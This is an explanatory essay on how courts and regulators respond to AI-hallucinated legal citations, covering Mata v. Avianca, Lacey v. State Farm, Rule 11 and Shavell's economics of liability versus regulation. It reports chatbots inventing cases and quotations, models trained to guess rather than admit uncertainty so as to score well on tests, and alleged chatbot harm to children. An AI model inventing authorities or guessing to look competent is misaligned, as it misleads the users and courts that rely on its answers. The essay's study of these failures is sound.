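# Court sanctions and regulators' rules as ways to govern AI misuse

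## How invented citations reach a court and who can respond

Courts, regulators and legislatures can govern the misuse of artificial intelligence (AI) either before or after it occurs. Under *ex post* (after-the-fact) control, they act on a particular person once misconduct or harm has occurred, as when a judge fines a lawyer. Under *ex ante* (advance) control, they set rules that everyone must follow, even if no one has been harmed yet. Economists and lawyers have long argued over which works better.

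A hallucinated citation is a reference, produced by an AI system, to a legal authority or quotation that does not exist. In 2023, a federal judge in New York sanctioned lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* for citing decisions that ChatGPT had made up, and courts in many countries have since met the same misconduct. Hallucinated citations offer an unusually good test of ways to govern AI misuse because courts and regulators have responded to much the same misconduct with different measures, which can be compared.

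### Why a language model invents a case

A language model learns from a very large body of text which words tend to follow which. American case citations have a rigid form: two party names, a volume number, the abbreviated title of a series of law reports, a page, a court and a year. That form appears so often in the training text that a model can reproduce it almost perfectly. It fills in the details less reliably, because the volume and page cannot be worked out from the names of the parties.

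*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) analyses errors about arbitrary facts, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model fresh from its initial training should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but most developers' tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for that response, so a model tuned to score well learns to guess. Models probably make similar errors with legal citations, because most court decisions are obscure. They invent quotations in the same way, by writing a sentence that would suit the opinion.

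In *LegalCiteBench*, Chen, Yin and Zhou (2026) asked 21 models with no search tool to name the authorities that real US opinions had relied on. No model scored above 7 out of 100. For 20 of the 21, more than 94% of the poor answers named a specific authority instead of declining to answer. Some of those authorities were real cases that the court had not cited, so the figure does not measure how often models invent citations.

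Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, had eight successive default versions of ChatGPT write legal documents and checked more than 8,000 citations. The early versions hallucinated about 25% of their citations, compared with 1.23% for the best version of mid-2024 and 6.57% for GPT-5.1. Newer models can do far better, at least on statutes, which are easier to cite because they form a closed list vastly smaller than case law. In *NitiBench+* (2026), a test on Thai statutes, 13 proprietary models invented almost no sections when citing from memory, while some small open models invented about a fifth of theirs.

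### Three faults in a citation

An invented case is a decision that no court issued. Some citations mix invented and real details. Liu and colleagues describe a Pennsylvania filing that cited "Tinch v. Video Industrial Services" under a database number belonging to an unrelated New York case.

A false quotation attributes words to a real opinion that does not contain them. In a Colorado case that Liu and colleagues also describe, the plaintiff attributed a sentence to *Chambers v. NASCO*, a Supreme Court decision on courts' power to punish bad-faith litigation, but the sentence does not appear in that decision.

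A misattributed case is a real case that does not support the point it is cited for, even if the filer quotes it correctly. Strictly, this is not a hallucinated citation, although AI tools often cause it. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, counts misattribution in 933 of the 2,203 court matters on one public tracker. Demir also showed how it can arise by giving models passages from real opinions and asking them to choose the cited case's holding from a list. When the list did not include the right holding, generative models still chose a wrong one 38% to 86% of the time, although "none of these" was an option.

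The faults differ most in how hard they are to prove. Anyone with a good database can expose an invented case in minutes, and checking a quotation takes little longer once the opinion is open. Misattribution requires reading and judgment. *Position* (Taranukhin and Shwartz, 2026) gives the example of a person who has lost a federal case against a government department and asks how long there is to appeal. An answer of 30 days can cite a real and relevant rule and still be wrong, because a neighbouring paragraph allows 60 days when a federal agency is a party. Honest lawyers also disagree about how far a precedent reaches. A court can therefore forbid invented cases almost without exception, but a ban on misattribution would soon cover ordinary weak arguments, which judges have always dealt with by rejecting them.

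### From draft to docket

The sanctions order in *Lacey v. State Farm*, C.D. Cal. (2025), lets readers follow one filing almost hour by hour. The case was an insurance dispute in the federal trial court for central California. The court had appointed a special master, an outsider who handles part of a case, to decide which documents the insurer could withhold. The special master, retired magistrate judge Michael Wilner, asked both sides for a further brief.

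A lawyer at Ellis George, one of the plaintiff's two firms, used AI to produce an outline. According to the ABA Journal, his tools were CoCounsel, Westlaw Precision and Google Gemini. The makers of such tools have the earliest chance to stop an invented case, by checking every citation against a database before showing it to the user. Such checking is difficult. When Liu and colleagues gave GPT-5 search tools and a set of briefs with planted errors, it found 84.4% of the errors, but only 40.8% of the passages it flagged were faulty. A system built on the later Claude Opus 4.8 raised fewer false alarms but missed more errors. Free databases also lack many decisions and page numbers, so a missing record does not prove that a case is invented.

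The drafter could have looked up the cases, or at least told his colleagues where the outline came from, but he did neither. The lawyers at the second firm, K&L Gates, put the material into the brief without checking it or asking about its origin. About nine of the 27 citations were wrong in some way, and at least two of the cited cases did not exist.

The opponent had no chance to object first, since both sides filed at the same time. In other cases the opponent catches the error. Sullivan & Cromwell (2026), a leading Wall Street firm, wrote to the federal bankruptcy court in Manhattan in April 2026 to correct a motion it had filed nine days earlier. Above the Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Files Emergency ‘Please Don’t Sanction Us For All These…’* (2026) recounts that the firm told the judge it had mandatory AI training and a separate review of citations, but its lawyers had not followed the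 AI policy and the review had missed the errors. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that the opposing firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, noticed them. Opponents may also have a financial reason to speak up. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) notes a ruling in which the court sanctioned the filer's lawyer but awarded the other side nothing because it had not alerted the court.

Court clerks do little to stop invented citations. The *Lacey* brief went to Wilner through a private dispute-resolution company instead of a clerk, but a clerk would probably have accepted it. Under the federal rules, reprinted in *Rules and Laws for Civil Actions* (2025), a clerk must not refuse a paper solely because its form is wrong, and nothing in that rule suggests that a clerk may refuse one for bad law.

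The brief reached Wilner around noon on 14 April 2025, and its authorities partly persuaded him until he looked them up. He could not find one case, *Booth v. Allstate*, and a long quotation from another was not in the opinion. He emailed the lawyers at about four o'clock. Two hours later they sent a revised brief that removed those two errors but still contained about half a dozen others, and they described the original errors as inadvertent. They disclosed the use of AI only after he issued a show-cause order, which requires its recipients to explain why they should not be sanctioned. On 5 May he struck the briefs, ordered the two firms to pay $31,100 and denied the plaintiff's motion for the documents she wanted, although she had done nothing wrong.

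Judges are the last check, and they can also miss invented citations. Wilner wrote that he nearly put the invented material into an order of his own, and Demir notes that the tracker already includes judges' orders. Even a careful judge can spread an invented case. The judge in *Mata* attached one to his opinion as a warning, and the two main legal databases, Westlaw and Lexis, briefly carried its text with working links, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

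The chain is shorter when litigants represent themselves, because the same person drafts and signs the filing. That person often has no subscription to a legal database and does not know that a chatbot can make up a case. Measures that work only through the legal profession do not reach these litigants, who account for about 60% of the known US cases, according to UNC Law Library.

### The instruments

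| Instrument | Who makes it | Whom it binds | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanction | The judge in the case | The lawyer, firm or party named in the order | The sanction is itself the response to a breach: a fine, a costs order, a struck filing or a dismissed case. Defying it can be contempt of court |
| Professional discipline | The body that licenses lawyers | Licensed lawyers only | A reprimand, suspension or loss of the licence |
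| Guidance | A regulator or a court | Nobody | No penalty of its own, though a judge may use it to decide what a careful lawyer would have done |
| Standing order | A judge or a court | Everyone with a case before that judge or court | A sanction |
| Court rule | A court or court system | Everyone who files in the courts it covers | A sanction or a struck filing |
| Statute | A legislature | Whomever the statute covers | The civil or criminal penalties that the statute lays down |

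Under a certification rule, whoever signs a filing vouches that its authorities exist and are accurately cited. Demir reports that Texas has proposed one that also covers quotations and holdings. Of the six instruments, a statute is best able to reach the makers of AI tools, while the others act mainly on the people who use the tools.

In US federal courts, the trial judges of a district adopt local rules by majority vote, after public notice and a chance to comment. A single judge can issue a standing order without these steps, but may not penalise anyone for violating a requirement that appears only in that order unless the person had actual notice of it in the particular case.

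Most federal sanctions for hallucinated citations rest on Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which does not mention AI. A lawyer or self-represented litigant who presents a paper to the court certifies that its legal arguments have a basis in existing law or in a serious argument for changing it, to the best of their knowledge "formed after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". If the signer made no such inquiry, the court may impose a sanction after notice and a chance to respond, and must normally hold the signer's law firm jointly responsible. An opponent who wants sanctions must first give the filer 21 days to withdraw or correct the paper, but a judge can issue a show-cause order without waiting. The sanction may be no greater than needed to deter the offender or "others similarly situated" from repeating the conduct. Rule 11 does not cover disputes over the disclosure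 of documents, and in *Lacey* Wilner also invoked the rule on disclosure and the court's inherent power to punish bad faith.

Rule 11 is itself a form of advance control, and courts made it. The Supreme Court adopted the civil rules by order in December 1937 and sent them to Congress the next month, according to U.S. Courts' *Federal Rules of Civil Procedure*. The same judge may thus sanction one lawyer and sign a standing order for everyone else. The distinction between deciding a case and setting a rule is therefore more useful than the one between courts and regulators. Even that distinction is not always clear, because a judge deciding a case may have the wider profession in mind. In *Lacey*, Wilner accepted that exposure alone would keep the lawyers from repeating their conduct, but he imposed further sanctions to deter other lawyers.

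### Three yardsticks

Speed is the time from the first known harm to a binding response. Guidance can appear within weeks, but it doesn't count because it binds nobody. A sanction counts and can come quickly (three weeks in *Lacey*), but it binds only the people named in the order. The date of a response therefore means little without a note of who was bound.

Consistency means treating like conduct alike, so unequal penalties are inconsistent only when no difference in conduct explains them. The difficulty is deciding which conduct is alike. Two filings may each contain two invented cases, but one filer admitted the error at once and the other submitted a second defective brief, which Wilner thought was perhaps the worst part of the affair. It is also debatable whether a self-represented litigant who trusted a chatbot has done the same thing as a lawyer who trusted one.

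Deterrence is a change in conduct among people who have not been caught, so a sanctioned lawyer who never reoffends does not count. It is the hardest of the three to measure because, as UNC Law Library points out, the known cases include only those where someone was caught and a court reported it. The number of known cases can rise because more people draft with AI or more opponents check citations, even if the typical user becomes more careful. For a sound estimate, researchers would need to know the share of all filings that contain a hallucinated citation before and after a sanction or rule, and the same share in courts that had neither.

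## When lawsuits work better than rules: the theory

Economists who compare lawsuits with rules mostly reason from incentives, asking how a person who wants to keep costs down would act under the threat of a lawsuit and under a rule. The standard comparison is *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), by Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School. It compares liability, under which people who cause harm must pay for it, with safety regulation, under which an authority sets precautions beforehand. In this literature, the better system is the one that gives society the lower total cost of accidents and precautions.

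### Shavell's four conditions

According to Shavell, the choice between lawsuits and rules depends on who knows more about the risk, whether those who cause harm could pay for it, whether they might escape being sued, and how much each system costs to run.

One argument for liability is that the people who create a risk often know more about it than regulators do. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, gives the example of someone who chops down a tree in a backyard and hits the neighbour's garage. No official could know much about that danger, but the tree's owner does, and has a reason to use that knowledge if the law makes the owner pay for the damage. Regulators are better placed when recognising the danger takes medical or ecological expertise.

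Liability is weaker when those who cause harm can't pay for all of it or might never be sued. A dam collapse can cost more than the dam's owner has. A person with lung cancer may never learn whether it came from a workplace, X-rays or natural causes. If a harm is spread thinly over thousands of people, perhaps none of them will find it worth suing.

Liability has an advantage in running costs because courts examine conduct only after harm has occurred, whereas inspectors have to check careful and careless people alike. Shavell (2012) added that courts, with fewer people to examine, should tend to examine each in more detail. Individual lawsuits are expensive, though. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2008) cites estimates that legal and other costs equal or exceed what victims receive. Victims also sue for the money, not to deter other people, so nobody brings a suit that would cost more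 than the harm was worth, even where a trivial precaution would have prevented the harm. Suing would often cost a litigant more than the hour lost looking for an invented case was worth, which is one reason it matters that judges can issue show-cause orders without waiting for a motion.

### A worked example

Suppose a precaution costs 10 and cuts the chance of a loss of 150 from 0.2 to 0.1. The expected loss is 30 without the precaution and 15 with it. Spending 10 to save 15 leaves society 5 better off, so the precaution is worth taking.

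In Shavell's 1983 model, society wants to minimise *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*, where *x* is spending on care, *p*(*x*) is the chance of an accident at that level of spending, and *h* is the harm. An injurer who faces liability minimises something slightly different:

*x* + *p*(*x*) × *q* × min(*h*, *y*)

Here *q* is the chance that the victim sues and *y* is the injurer's assets. The last term is the smaller of the harm and the assets, since nobody can pay more than they have. If every victim sues and the injurer can pay in full, the two expressions are identical, and the injurer takes exactly as much care as society would want.

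If the injurer has only 60 in assets, the precaution lowers its expected payment from 12 to 6. That saving is less than the precaution's cost of 10, so the injurer skips it. An injurer who can pay in full but is sued only half the time also skips it, because the expected payment falls from 15 to 7.5, a saving of only 7.5. With these numbers, an injurer who is certain to be sued takes the precaution only if it has more than 100 in assets, and one who can pay in full takes it only if it is sued more than two-thirds of the time.

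Courts can make up for a low chance of suit by raising damages. Under Shavell's formula, damages equal the harm divided by the chance of suit. If half of all injurers escape suit, damages of 300 for a harm of 150 restore the incentive that injurers would have if suit were certain. Raising damages has no effect on an injurer who has only 150, because that person loses 150 whether the court awards 150 or 300.

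A rule that requires the precaution can avoid these problems, but a regulator who cannot tell people apart must apply it to everyone. If the precaution costs one of them 20, the rule wastes 5, because that person spends 20 to prevent an expected loss of 15. Suppose 70 out of 100 people can take the precaution for 10, and the other 30 can take it only for 20. If liability works perfectly, only the 70 take the precaution, and society gains 350. A uniform rule also gains 350 from the first group but loses 150 on the second, which leaves 200. If each of the 100 has only 60 in assets, liability achieves nothing, so the uniform rule is better by 200.

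Shavell assumes that people must meet the regulator's standard before they can engage in the activity, and says in a note that patchy enforcement would not essentially change the analysis. It changes a good deal for court filings, because a clerk cannot turn away a brief for citing an invented case. A court can enforce a citation rule only by penalising the filer afterwards, so the filer's assets and chance of escaping the penalty matter again. Rules still have one advantage, since a court can penalise the missing precaution whether or not a loss follows. In the example, assets of 60 were too small for liability to work, but a fine of 60 for skipping the precaution is enough if inspectors catch more than one offender in six.

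### An injurer who cannot pay

Economists call injurers judgment-proof if they cannot pay the full damages or fine that a court could order. The bankruptcy of Character.AI, whose users chat with AI characters, shows how a company's assets limit what lawsuits can recover from it. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) describes investigations by US states and private lawsuits alleging that the company's chatbots pushed children to suicide and self-harm.

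Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). AiSeek's *Character.AI Enters Bankruptcy Sale Process* (2026) reported that the company put its assets and its liabilities at $50 million to $100 million each. On 2 December, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) named a winning bidder, which had offered over $32 million in cash and other consideration for the company's platform. Disney had separately bid $20 million, mainly for a licence to some of the company's intellectual property. Both sales need the court's approval, and the hearing is on 7 and 8 December.

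If the court approves both deals, the platform sale will bring in $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International, and Disney's bid will add up to $20 million, before bankruptcy costs. Families who win damages will have to share that money with the other creditors, unless an insurer or another defendant pays. American law also allows a bankruptcy court to sell assets free of earlier claims, so a service can continue under a new owner while people with claims against the old one can collect only from the proceeds of the sale.

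Deterrence depends on what a company's owners foresee. If a possible harm is larger than everything the company owns, the victims will bear the excess, and the owners have too little reason to spend money on preventing it. Shavell lists several remedies: safety regulation, criminal liability, a minimum level of assets for anyone entering a risky business, and vicarious liability, which makes someone with control over the injurer pay as well. Rule 11 already includes a version of vicarious liability, since it holds a signer's law firm jointly responsible.

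Courts can also impose penalties that do not depend on the offender's ability to pay. Someone who cannot afford a large fine can still lose a case, if they are a self-represented litigant, or a licence, if they are a lawyer.

### Rules and standards

The law can state a duty precisely or loosely. "Drive no faster than 55 miles an hour" is a rule, because a driver can know before setting out what it requires. "Drive at a reasonable speed" is a standard, because a judge decides afterwards what was reasonable. Despite its name, Rule 11 is largely a standard, since it requires an inquiry "reasonable under the circumstances". A requirement to open every cited case in a legal database before signing would be a rule.

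Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, treats the choice between rules and standards largely as a question of cost. Rules typically cost more to create because someone has to work out in advance what the law requires. Standards cost more to use because people deciding how to act, and judges later reviewing what they did, have to work that out each time.

Suppose a rule costs 1,000 to write and 1 per case to apply, and a standard costs 100 to write and 3 per case. After *n* cases the rule has cost 1,000 + *n* and the standard 100 + 3*n*. Both total 1,450 at 450 cases. With 100 cases the standard is cheaper by 700, and with 1,000 cases the rule is cheaper by 1,100.

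The count of cases should include every time someone works out what the law requires, and most of those never reach a judge. Lawyers sign filings every working day, so a duty to check citations would pass 450 uses almost at once, which favours a rule. But the calculation assumes that the rule lasts. If the technology changes so fast that someone must rewrite the rule every 300 cases, each version costs 1,300, while the standard costs 1,000 over the first 300 cases and 900 over each 300 after that. A rule about checking citations should last longer than a rule about particular AI products, because the duty stays the same when the products change.

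Kaplow also argues that people are more likely to obey the law if they can easily find out what it requires before they act. A lawyer may know from experience what a reasonable inquiry involves, but a self-represented litigant probably does not, and would gain more from a rule that specifies where to look up a case.

Kaplow argues that a law's crudeness depends on how detailed it is, not on whether its content is set before or after people act. People often complain that rules are crude because they forbid some harmless conduct and permit some harmful conduct. A duty to disclose any use of AI, for example, could catch a lawyer who used it only to correct spelling and miss one who copied an invented case from a colleague's notes. But a rule can have a dozen exceptions, and a judge applying a standard may look at only one or two facts.

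The choice between rules and standards is also separate from the choice between control in advance and control after the fact. A regulator can issue a vague standard, and a judge deciding one case can announce a precise requirement that later judges follow. If enough judges hold that citing an unread case is never reasonable, Rule 11's standard works like a rule on that point, even though its text hasn't changed.

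### Using both controls

Lawmakers can use liability and regulation together. Shavell shows why with an example in which an accident would cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm, depending on who causes it. Injurers know how much harm they could do, but the regulator knows only the range. If the regulator acts alone, its best rule requires everyone to spend $86.12 on care, the right amount for someone who would cause the average harm of $55,000. That is too much for people who would cause less harm and too little for those who would cause more.

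| Injurers' assets | Chance of suit | Better control if used alone | Best required spending if liability also applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 90% | Liability | $70 |
| $70,000 | 65% | Liability | $76 |
| $60,000 | 50% | Regulation | $86.12 |

When liability is fairly strong, the regulator can require less. The $70 requirement changes the behaviour only of people who would cause less than about $13,000 of harm, because the threat of a lawsuit already leads everyone else to spend more than $70. When liability is weak, as in the bottom row, it adds nothing, and the regulator should set the requirement as if liability did not exist.

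In *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (1990), Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen reached a similar conclusion from a different starting point. They studied negligence, under which injurers pay only if they took less care than the court thinks they should have. If injurers are unsure how much care a court will require, some take too little and others take too much. A minimum safety standard corrects the shortfall, and they found that this standard should again be lower than it would be without liability. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998) closed a gap in their proof by adding an assumption.

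This reasoning applies fairly well to checking citations. A modest rule, such as a duty to confirm that every cited case exists, could set the minimum. Judges could then use the general duty of reasonable inquiry against misattributed cases, for which a precise rule is hard to write. A lawyer who met the minimum could still be sanctioned for reading a case carelessly, just as a company that complies with safety regulations generally remains liable for the harm it causes.

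Shavell extends the model to a danger that the regulator understands and injurers underestimate. With assets of $80,000 and a 90% chance of suit, the best minimum rises from $70 to $81 if the true harm is $10,000 more than people think. A self-represented litigant who assumes that a chatbot looks up the cases it cites makes this sort of mistake, and a threat of sanctions has little effect on someone who sees no danger. But Shavell has in mind risks too complex or technical to explain to the people who create them, whereas the risk that a chatbot will invent a case can be explained in one sentence. Cheap published guidance may therefore do more good here than in the fields economists usually study.

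### Regulation by litigation

A plaintiff can use a lawsuit to change how a whole industry behaves, as well as to make someone pay for past harm. Regulation by litigation is the use of lawsuits, and the settlements they produce, to set general standards of conduct that would otherwise need a statute or a rulemaking. In a US rulemaking, an agency normally publishes a proposal, takes public comments, explains its final decision and defends it in court if someone challenges it.

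*Regulation through Litigation* (Viscusi, 2002) collects studies of lawsuits over cigarettes, guns, breast implants and other products. Its main criticism is that plaintiffs used the financial threat of a lawsuit to make companies accept negotiated policies, with less public input and accountability than in government regulation.

Tobacco is the largest example. In 1998, 46 states settled with the major cigarette companies, which agreed to limit their marketing and pay the states. Viscusi and Hersch (2009), in *Tobacco Regulation through Litigation*, found that most of the payments worked like an excise tax on cigarettes, although no legislature had passed one through the usual steps. Each state's payments closely followed its medical costs from smoking, but political factors also affected the amounts. The companies' spending on advertising and marketing later rose, mostly through price discounts.

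Morriss, Yandle and Dorchak (2004), in *Regulating by Litigation*, examined a suit by a federal regulator, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), against the makers of heavy-duty diesel engines. According to a review published by the Federalist Society, a conservative and libertarian legal organisation, the three case studies in their later book, *Regulation by Litigation* (2009), are the diesel suit, private suits over asbestos and silica dust, and the suits against tobacco companies.

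The diesel dispute began with a laboratory test. To pass, an engine had to stay within a limit on nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog, while running through a fixed pattern of speeds and loads. By the 1990s, computers controlled how the engines injected fuel. The EPA alleged that engine makers had programmed these computers to save fuel during steady highway driving, which the test hardly covered, and that this made emissions much higher. The critics say that the EPA had itself approved these electronic controls, and that the makers had developed them largely in response to earlier regulation.

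The agency wanted emissions to fall quickly. It had already set a stricter limit for 2004, but another rule would have come too slowly because the Clean Air Act gives makers of heavy-duty engines about four years' notice of a new standard. In 1998 the government sued seven makers and settled with them through consent decrees, which are agreements that a court enters as its own orders. Most of the makers promised to meet the 2004 limit by October 2002. The seven made nearly all the heavy-duty diesel engines sold in the country, so the settlements had nearly the same effect as a national rule.

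Some of them had trouble meeting the new deadline. Three years after the decree, Detroit Diesel and Caterpillar asked the court to review and modify it, according to Judge Kennedy's *Memorandum Opinion and Order*. They had to seek release from terms they had signed, whereas a company that dislikes a regulation can ask the agency to amend it or challenge its legality.

In *Choosing How to Regulate*, Morriss and colleagues explain the agency's behaviour by its officials' incentives. Agencies can regulate through ordinary rulemaking, negotiated rulemaking or litigation, and their choice affects the content of the resulting regulation. Morriss and colleagues object to giving agencies this choice because agencies can use it to evade limits that Congress placed on them.

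*Taking Enforcement on its Own Terms*, a reply to the book, rejects this account of the diesel case and treats the suit as the ordinary enforcement action it purported to be, not as disguised rulemaking. The reply has force if the makers really had broken an existing ban on devices that defeat the test, because an agency does not need a new rule to enforce an old one. The 2002 deadline is harder to explain as enforcement than a fine would be, unless cleaner engines were a way to make up for past pollution.

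### The objections and the replies

Critics object mainly that the public cannot comment, that the parties bargain over the terms, and that a court may apply a new standard to past conduct.

The lack of public comment matters because a settlement affects people who are not parties to it, such as the truckers who buy the engines. This objection is weaker in federal pollution cases, where a long-standing Justice Department policy gives the public 30 days to comment on a proposed settlement, although by then the two sides have already agreed on the terms.

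Bargaining can distort policy because each side pursues its own interests. A state may want revenue, and an established company may accept a costly restriction if it also burdens competitors. Viscusi and Hersch tested for the second problem in tobacco, where the settlement raised antitrust concerns, but found no evident change in the industry's concentration.

The leading American decision on retroactive standards is *SEC v. Chenery* (1947). While the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) was supervising a utility holding company's reorganisation, the company's managers bought some of its preferred shares. The SEC refused to let them exchange those shares for stock in the new company on the same terms as other holders, although no regulation had forbidden the purchases. In 1943 the Supreme Court rejected the SEC's reasoning because it relied on court precedents that did not support the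 refusal. The SEC then reached the same result based on the statute and its own experience, and the Court upheld that decision in 1947.

Justice Murphy wrote in the 1947 opinion that an agency cannot foresee every problem, and that the choice between making a general rule and deciding case by case belongs mainly to the agency. An agency may apply a new principle to past conduct if doing so causes less harm than allowing a result that defeats the statute. The National Labor Relations Board, which handles disputes between employers and unions, has long made policy almost entirely by deciding cases.

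Lawson and Postell (2024) think later lawyers have read far too much into *Chenery*. They doubt that the Constitution allows agencies to make law by deciding cases, and would presume against such a power. They also call the decision's foundations flimsy because only four justices supported the opinion. Their argument concerns agencies, which have only the powers Congress gives them. Courts have always developed the law by deciding cases, so the argument does not apply directly to a judge who sanctions a lawyer.

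Defenders of litigation argue that lawsuits can help when regulators are inactive or poorly informed. Lytton (2008), in *Using Tort Litigation to Enhance Regulatory Policymaking*, uses suits against the gun industry and suits over sexual abuse by clergy to examine when litigation improves public policy. On this view, a suit can uncover information that regulators lack and push an issue onto their agenda. The clergy suits, for example, made internal church files public. But litigation can also provoke a legislature into restricting it, as the gun suits did in 2005, when Congress barred most suits against gun makers over crimes committed with their products.

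A related defence treats lawsuits as a temporary way to govern new risks. *Common Law Tort as a Transitional Regulatory Regime* argues that the threat of liability gives companies a reason to study a poorly understood danger and try different precautions, until lawmakers know enough to write the best ones into uniform rules. *Litigating Catastrophe* makes a more guarded case for lawsuits over very large risks. It argues that they are likely to help when no regulatory scheme exists, the defendant created the risk and the suit addresses the underlying cause, but that they may make the risk worse under the opposite conditions.

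### From a whole industry to one signer

All these writers study suits that win promises about future conduct from the main companies in an industry. A Rule 11 sanction, by contrast, disciplines one signer, and sometimes the signer's firm, for one filing. San Francisco's suit against deepfake websites is closer to the suits these writers study than *Mata* or *Lacey* is.

A Rule 11 sanction has features of both safety regulation and liability in Shavell's sense. It resembles regulation because a judge sets the amount to deter misconduct, not to match the opponent's loss, and can impose it on a filer whose invented cases fooled nobody. Its running costs are closer to those of liability, because judges usually look into how a lawyer prepared a brief only after a citation has proved faulty.

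The objection to bargained terms mostly doesn't apply to court sanctions, because the judge imposes the sanction and gains nothing from it, and a fine normally goes to the court. The objection about public comment applies only when a judge uses a sanction to announce a duty for the whole profession. That objection applies at least as strongly to a single judge's standing order.

Retroactivity is a weak objection to sanctions for citing invented cases. Rule 11 required a reasonable inquiry long before ChatGPT, and no lawyer could have thought it acceptable to cite a decision that did not exist. The objection would be stronger if a judge punished a lawyer for not disclosing the use of AI when nothing had required disclosure. Against that risk, the requirement that lawyers have actual notice of standing orders protects them better than *Chenery* protects companies.

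Lytton's argument about information applies well to court sanctions. A show-cause order requires lawyers to explain, on the public record, which tools they used and who failed to check the results, as the order in *Lacey* did. Rulemakers can learn from these accounts where checks would help most, at little cost to themselves. They learn less about the design of the AI tools, because their makers are not parties to the case.

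The diesel decrees worked like a rule because they bound nearly everyone who made the engines, so they are not a model for deterrence. A sanction can change the conduct of other lawyers only if they hear of it and believe that the penalty, weighted by the chance of being caught, outweighs the trouble of checking their citations.

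## US federal courts: sanctions from Mata v. Avianca to the appeals rulings of 2026

Judge Castel imposed the first federal sanction for hallucinated citations in *Mata v. Avianca* in June 2023, ordering two New York lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000. He took the heavy press coverage into account when he set the penalty. Later judges have quoted his opinion many times. The lawyers got into most of their trouble after they filed the invented cases.

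### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, alleging that a metal serving cart had hit his knee on a flight from El Salvador to New York. His lawyer, Steven Schwartz, filed the case in state court. Avianca moved it to a federal court where Schwartz was not admitted to practice, so Peter LoDuca, a colleague of more than 25 years, signed the filings while Schwartz continued to do the legal work.

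In January 2023 Avianca asked the court to dismiss the case because Mata had missed the two-year deadline in the Montreal Convention, the treaty on airlines' liability. Schwartz wanted to argue that an airline's bankruptcy had paused the two-year limit. His firm had no Westlaw or Lexis account, and its research service gave it only limited access to federal cases. He turned to ChatGPT, which he had never used before and took for a "super search engine". He first told it to argue his side, then asked for cases that supported the argument, and ChatGPT made them up. LoDuca read the brief for style, opened none of the cases, and signed it on 1 March under penalty of perjury.

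Two weeks later Avianca's lawyers replied that they could not find most of the cases, and named seven. LoDuca forwarded the reply to Schwartz without reading it, and neither man withdrew the brief. Castel looked for the cases himself, failed to find several, and in April ordered LoDuca to produce copies of nine decisions. LoDuca asked for another week, saying he was on vacation, when Schwartz was actually the one away.

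On 25 April LoDuca swore to an affidavit that Schwartz had written. Attached to it were purported copies or excerpts of eight of the nine decisions. In one of them, *Varghese*, a claim over a passenger's death changes without explanation into a claim by a different passenger whom the airline had kept off a flight. Castel called its legal analysis "gibberish". The affidavit did not mention that Schwartz had already searched for the full text of *Varghese* and failed to find it. Castel issued a show-cause order on 4 May, and three weeks later the lawyers admitted for the first time that the cases came from ChatGPT.

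Accounts differ on how many cases ChatGPT invented. According to the opinion, the lawyers acknowledged six. A seventh, *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines*, did not exist as cited, although the Supreme Court decided a real case of that name on a different question. *Harboring No Hallucinations* (Rodriguez, 2026) gives nine, the number of decisions the judge ordered LoDuca to produce.

Because Castel had raised the matter himself, he could sanction the lawyers only if they had acted in bad faith, and sloppy research alone would not have been enough. In Schwartz's case he relied on "conscious avoidance", which means knowing that something is very probably true and choosing not to confirm it. By 25 April Schwartz had read Avianca's reply, had understood that the court could not find the cases either, and had searched for one of them himself without finding it. In LoDuca's case the judge relied on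 the fact that LoDuca had signed the brief without making any inquiry, had sworn to an affidavit he knew nothing about, and had lied about the vacation. The judge wrote that the record would look quite different if the lawyers had told the truth in March or April.

The lawyers and the firm shared the $5,000 penalty. They also had to write to Mata and to each judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion. Castel thought a forced apology would be insincere, so he did not order one. He also did not order further training, since the firm had already arranged some. He awarded Avianca no legal fees because it had not asked for any.

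Mata lost his case the same day, because the court held that he had sued too late. Rodriguez points out that the federal appeals court for New York had never decided whether a bankruptcy can pause the Montreal Convention's time limit for suing. Mata might have lost anyway, but his lawyers had a real argument and supported it with invented cases.

### Two routes to a sanction

Rule 11 sets one sanctions procedure for opponents and another for judges. An opponent must write a separate motion describing the misconduct and serve it on the filer. If the filer withdraws or corrects the paper within 21 days, the opponent cannot file the motion. Otherwise the opponent can file it, and the court decides the motion and may order the filer to pay the opponent's legal fees.

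Once a judge issues a show-cause order, the filer can no longer avoid sanctions by withdrawing the paper. But the rule provides for fee awards only on an opponent's motion, so a penalty the judge initiates ordinarily goes to the court. The judge also cannot impose a fine if the parties settle before the order is issued.

Suppose an opponent's lawyer spends ten hours, at $400 an hour, establishing that three cases do not exist. If the lawyer serves a sanctions motion, the filer can withdraw the citations within 21 days and owe nothing. If the lawyer instead reports the fake cases in the next brief, the judge can fine the filer, but Rule 11 gives the lawyer's client no way to recover the $4,000. Either way, the client may end up paying for the work. Rodriguez adds that the waiting period in effect stops the opponent from telling the judge about invented cases that the judge may be relying on.

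Judges have other powers that partly fill these gaps. They have inherent power to punish bad faith, and a federal statute, section 1927, lets them make lawyers pay the extra costs they cause by needlessly prolonging a case. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), an Alabama case with five faulty citations, the judge used powers outside Rule 11 because the papers concerned a disclosure dispute.

Judges almost always start the sanctions process themselves. Rodriguez collected 50 federal decisions on whether to sanction lawyers under Rule 11 for hallucinated material, and lists the court as the initiator in all 50. The degree of fault a judge must find before acting on the court's own initiative is therefore decisive for nearly every lawyer who cites an invented case.

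### How much fault a court must find

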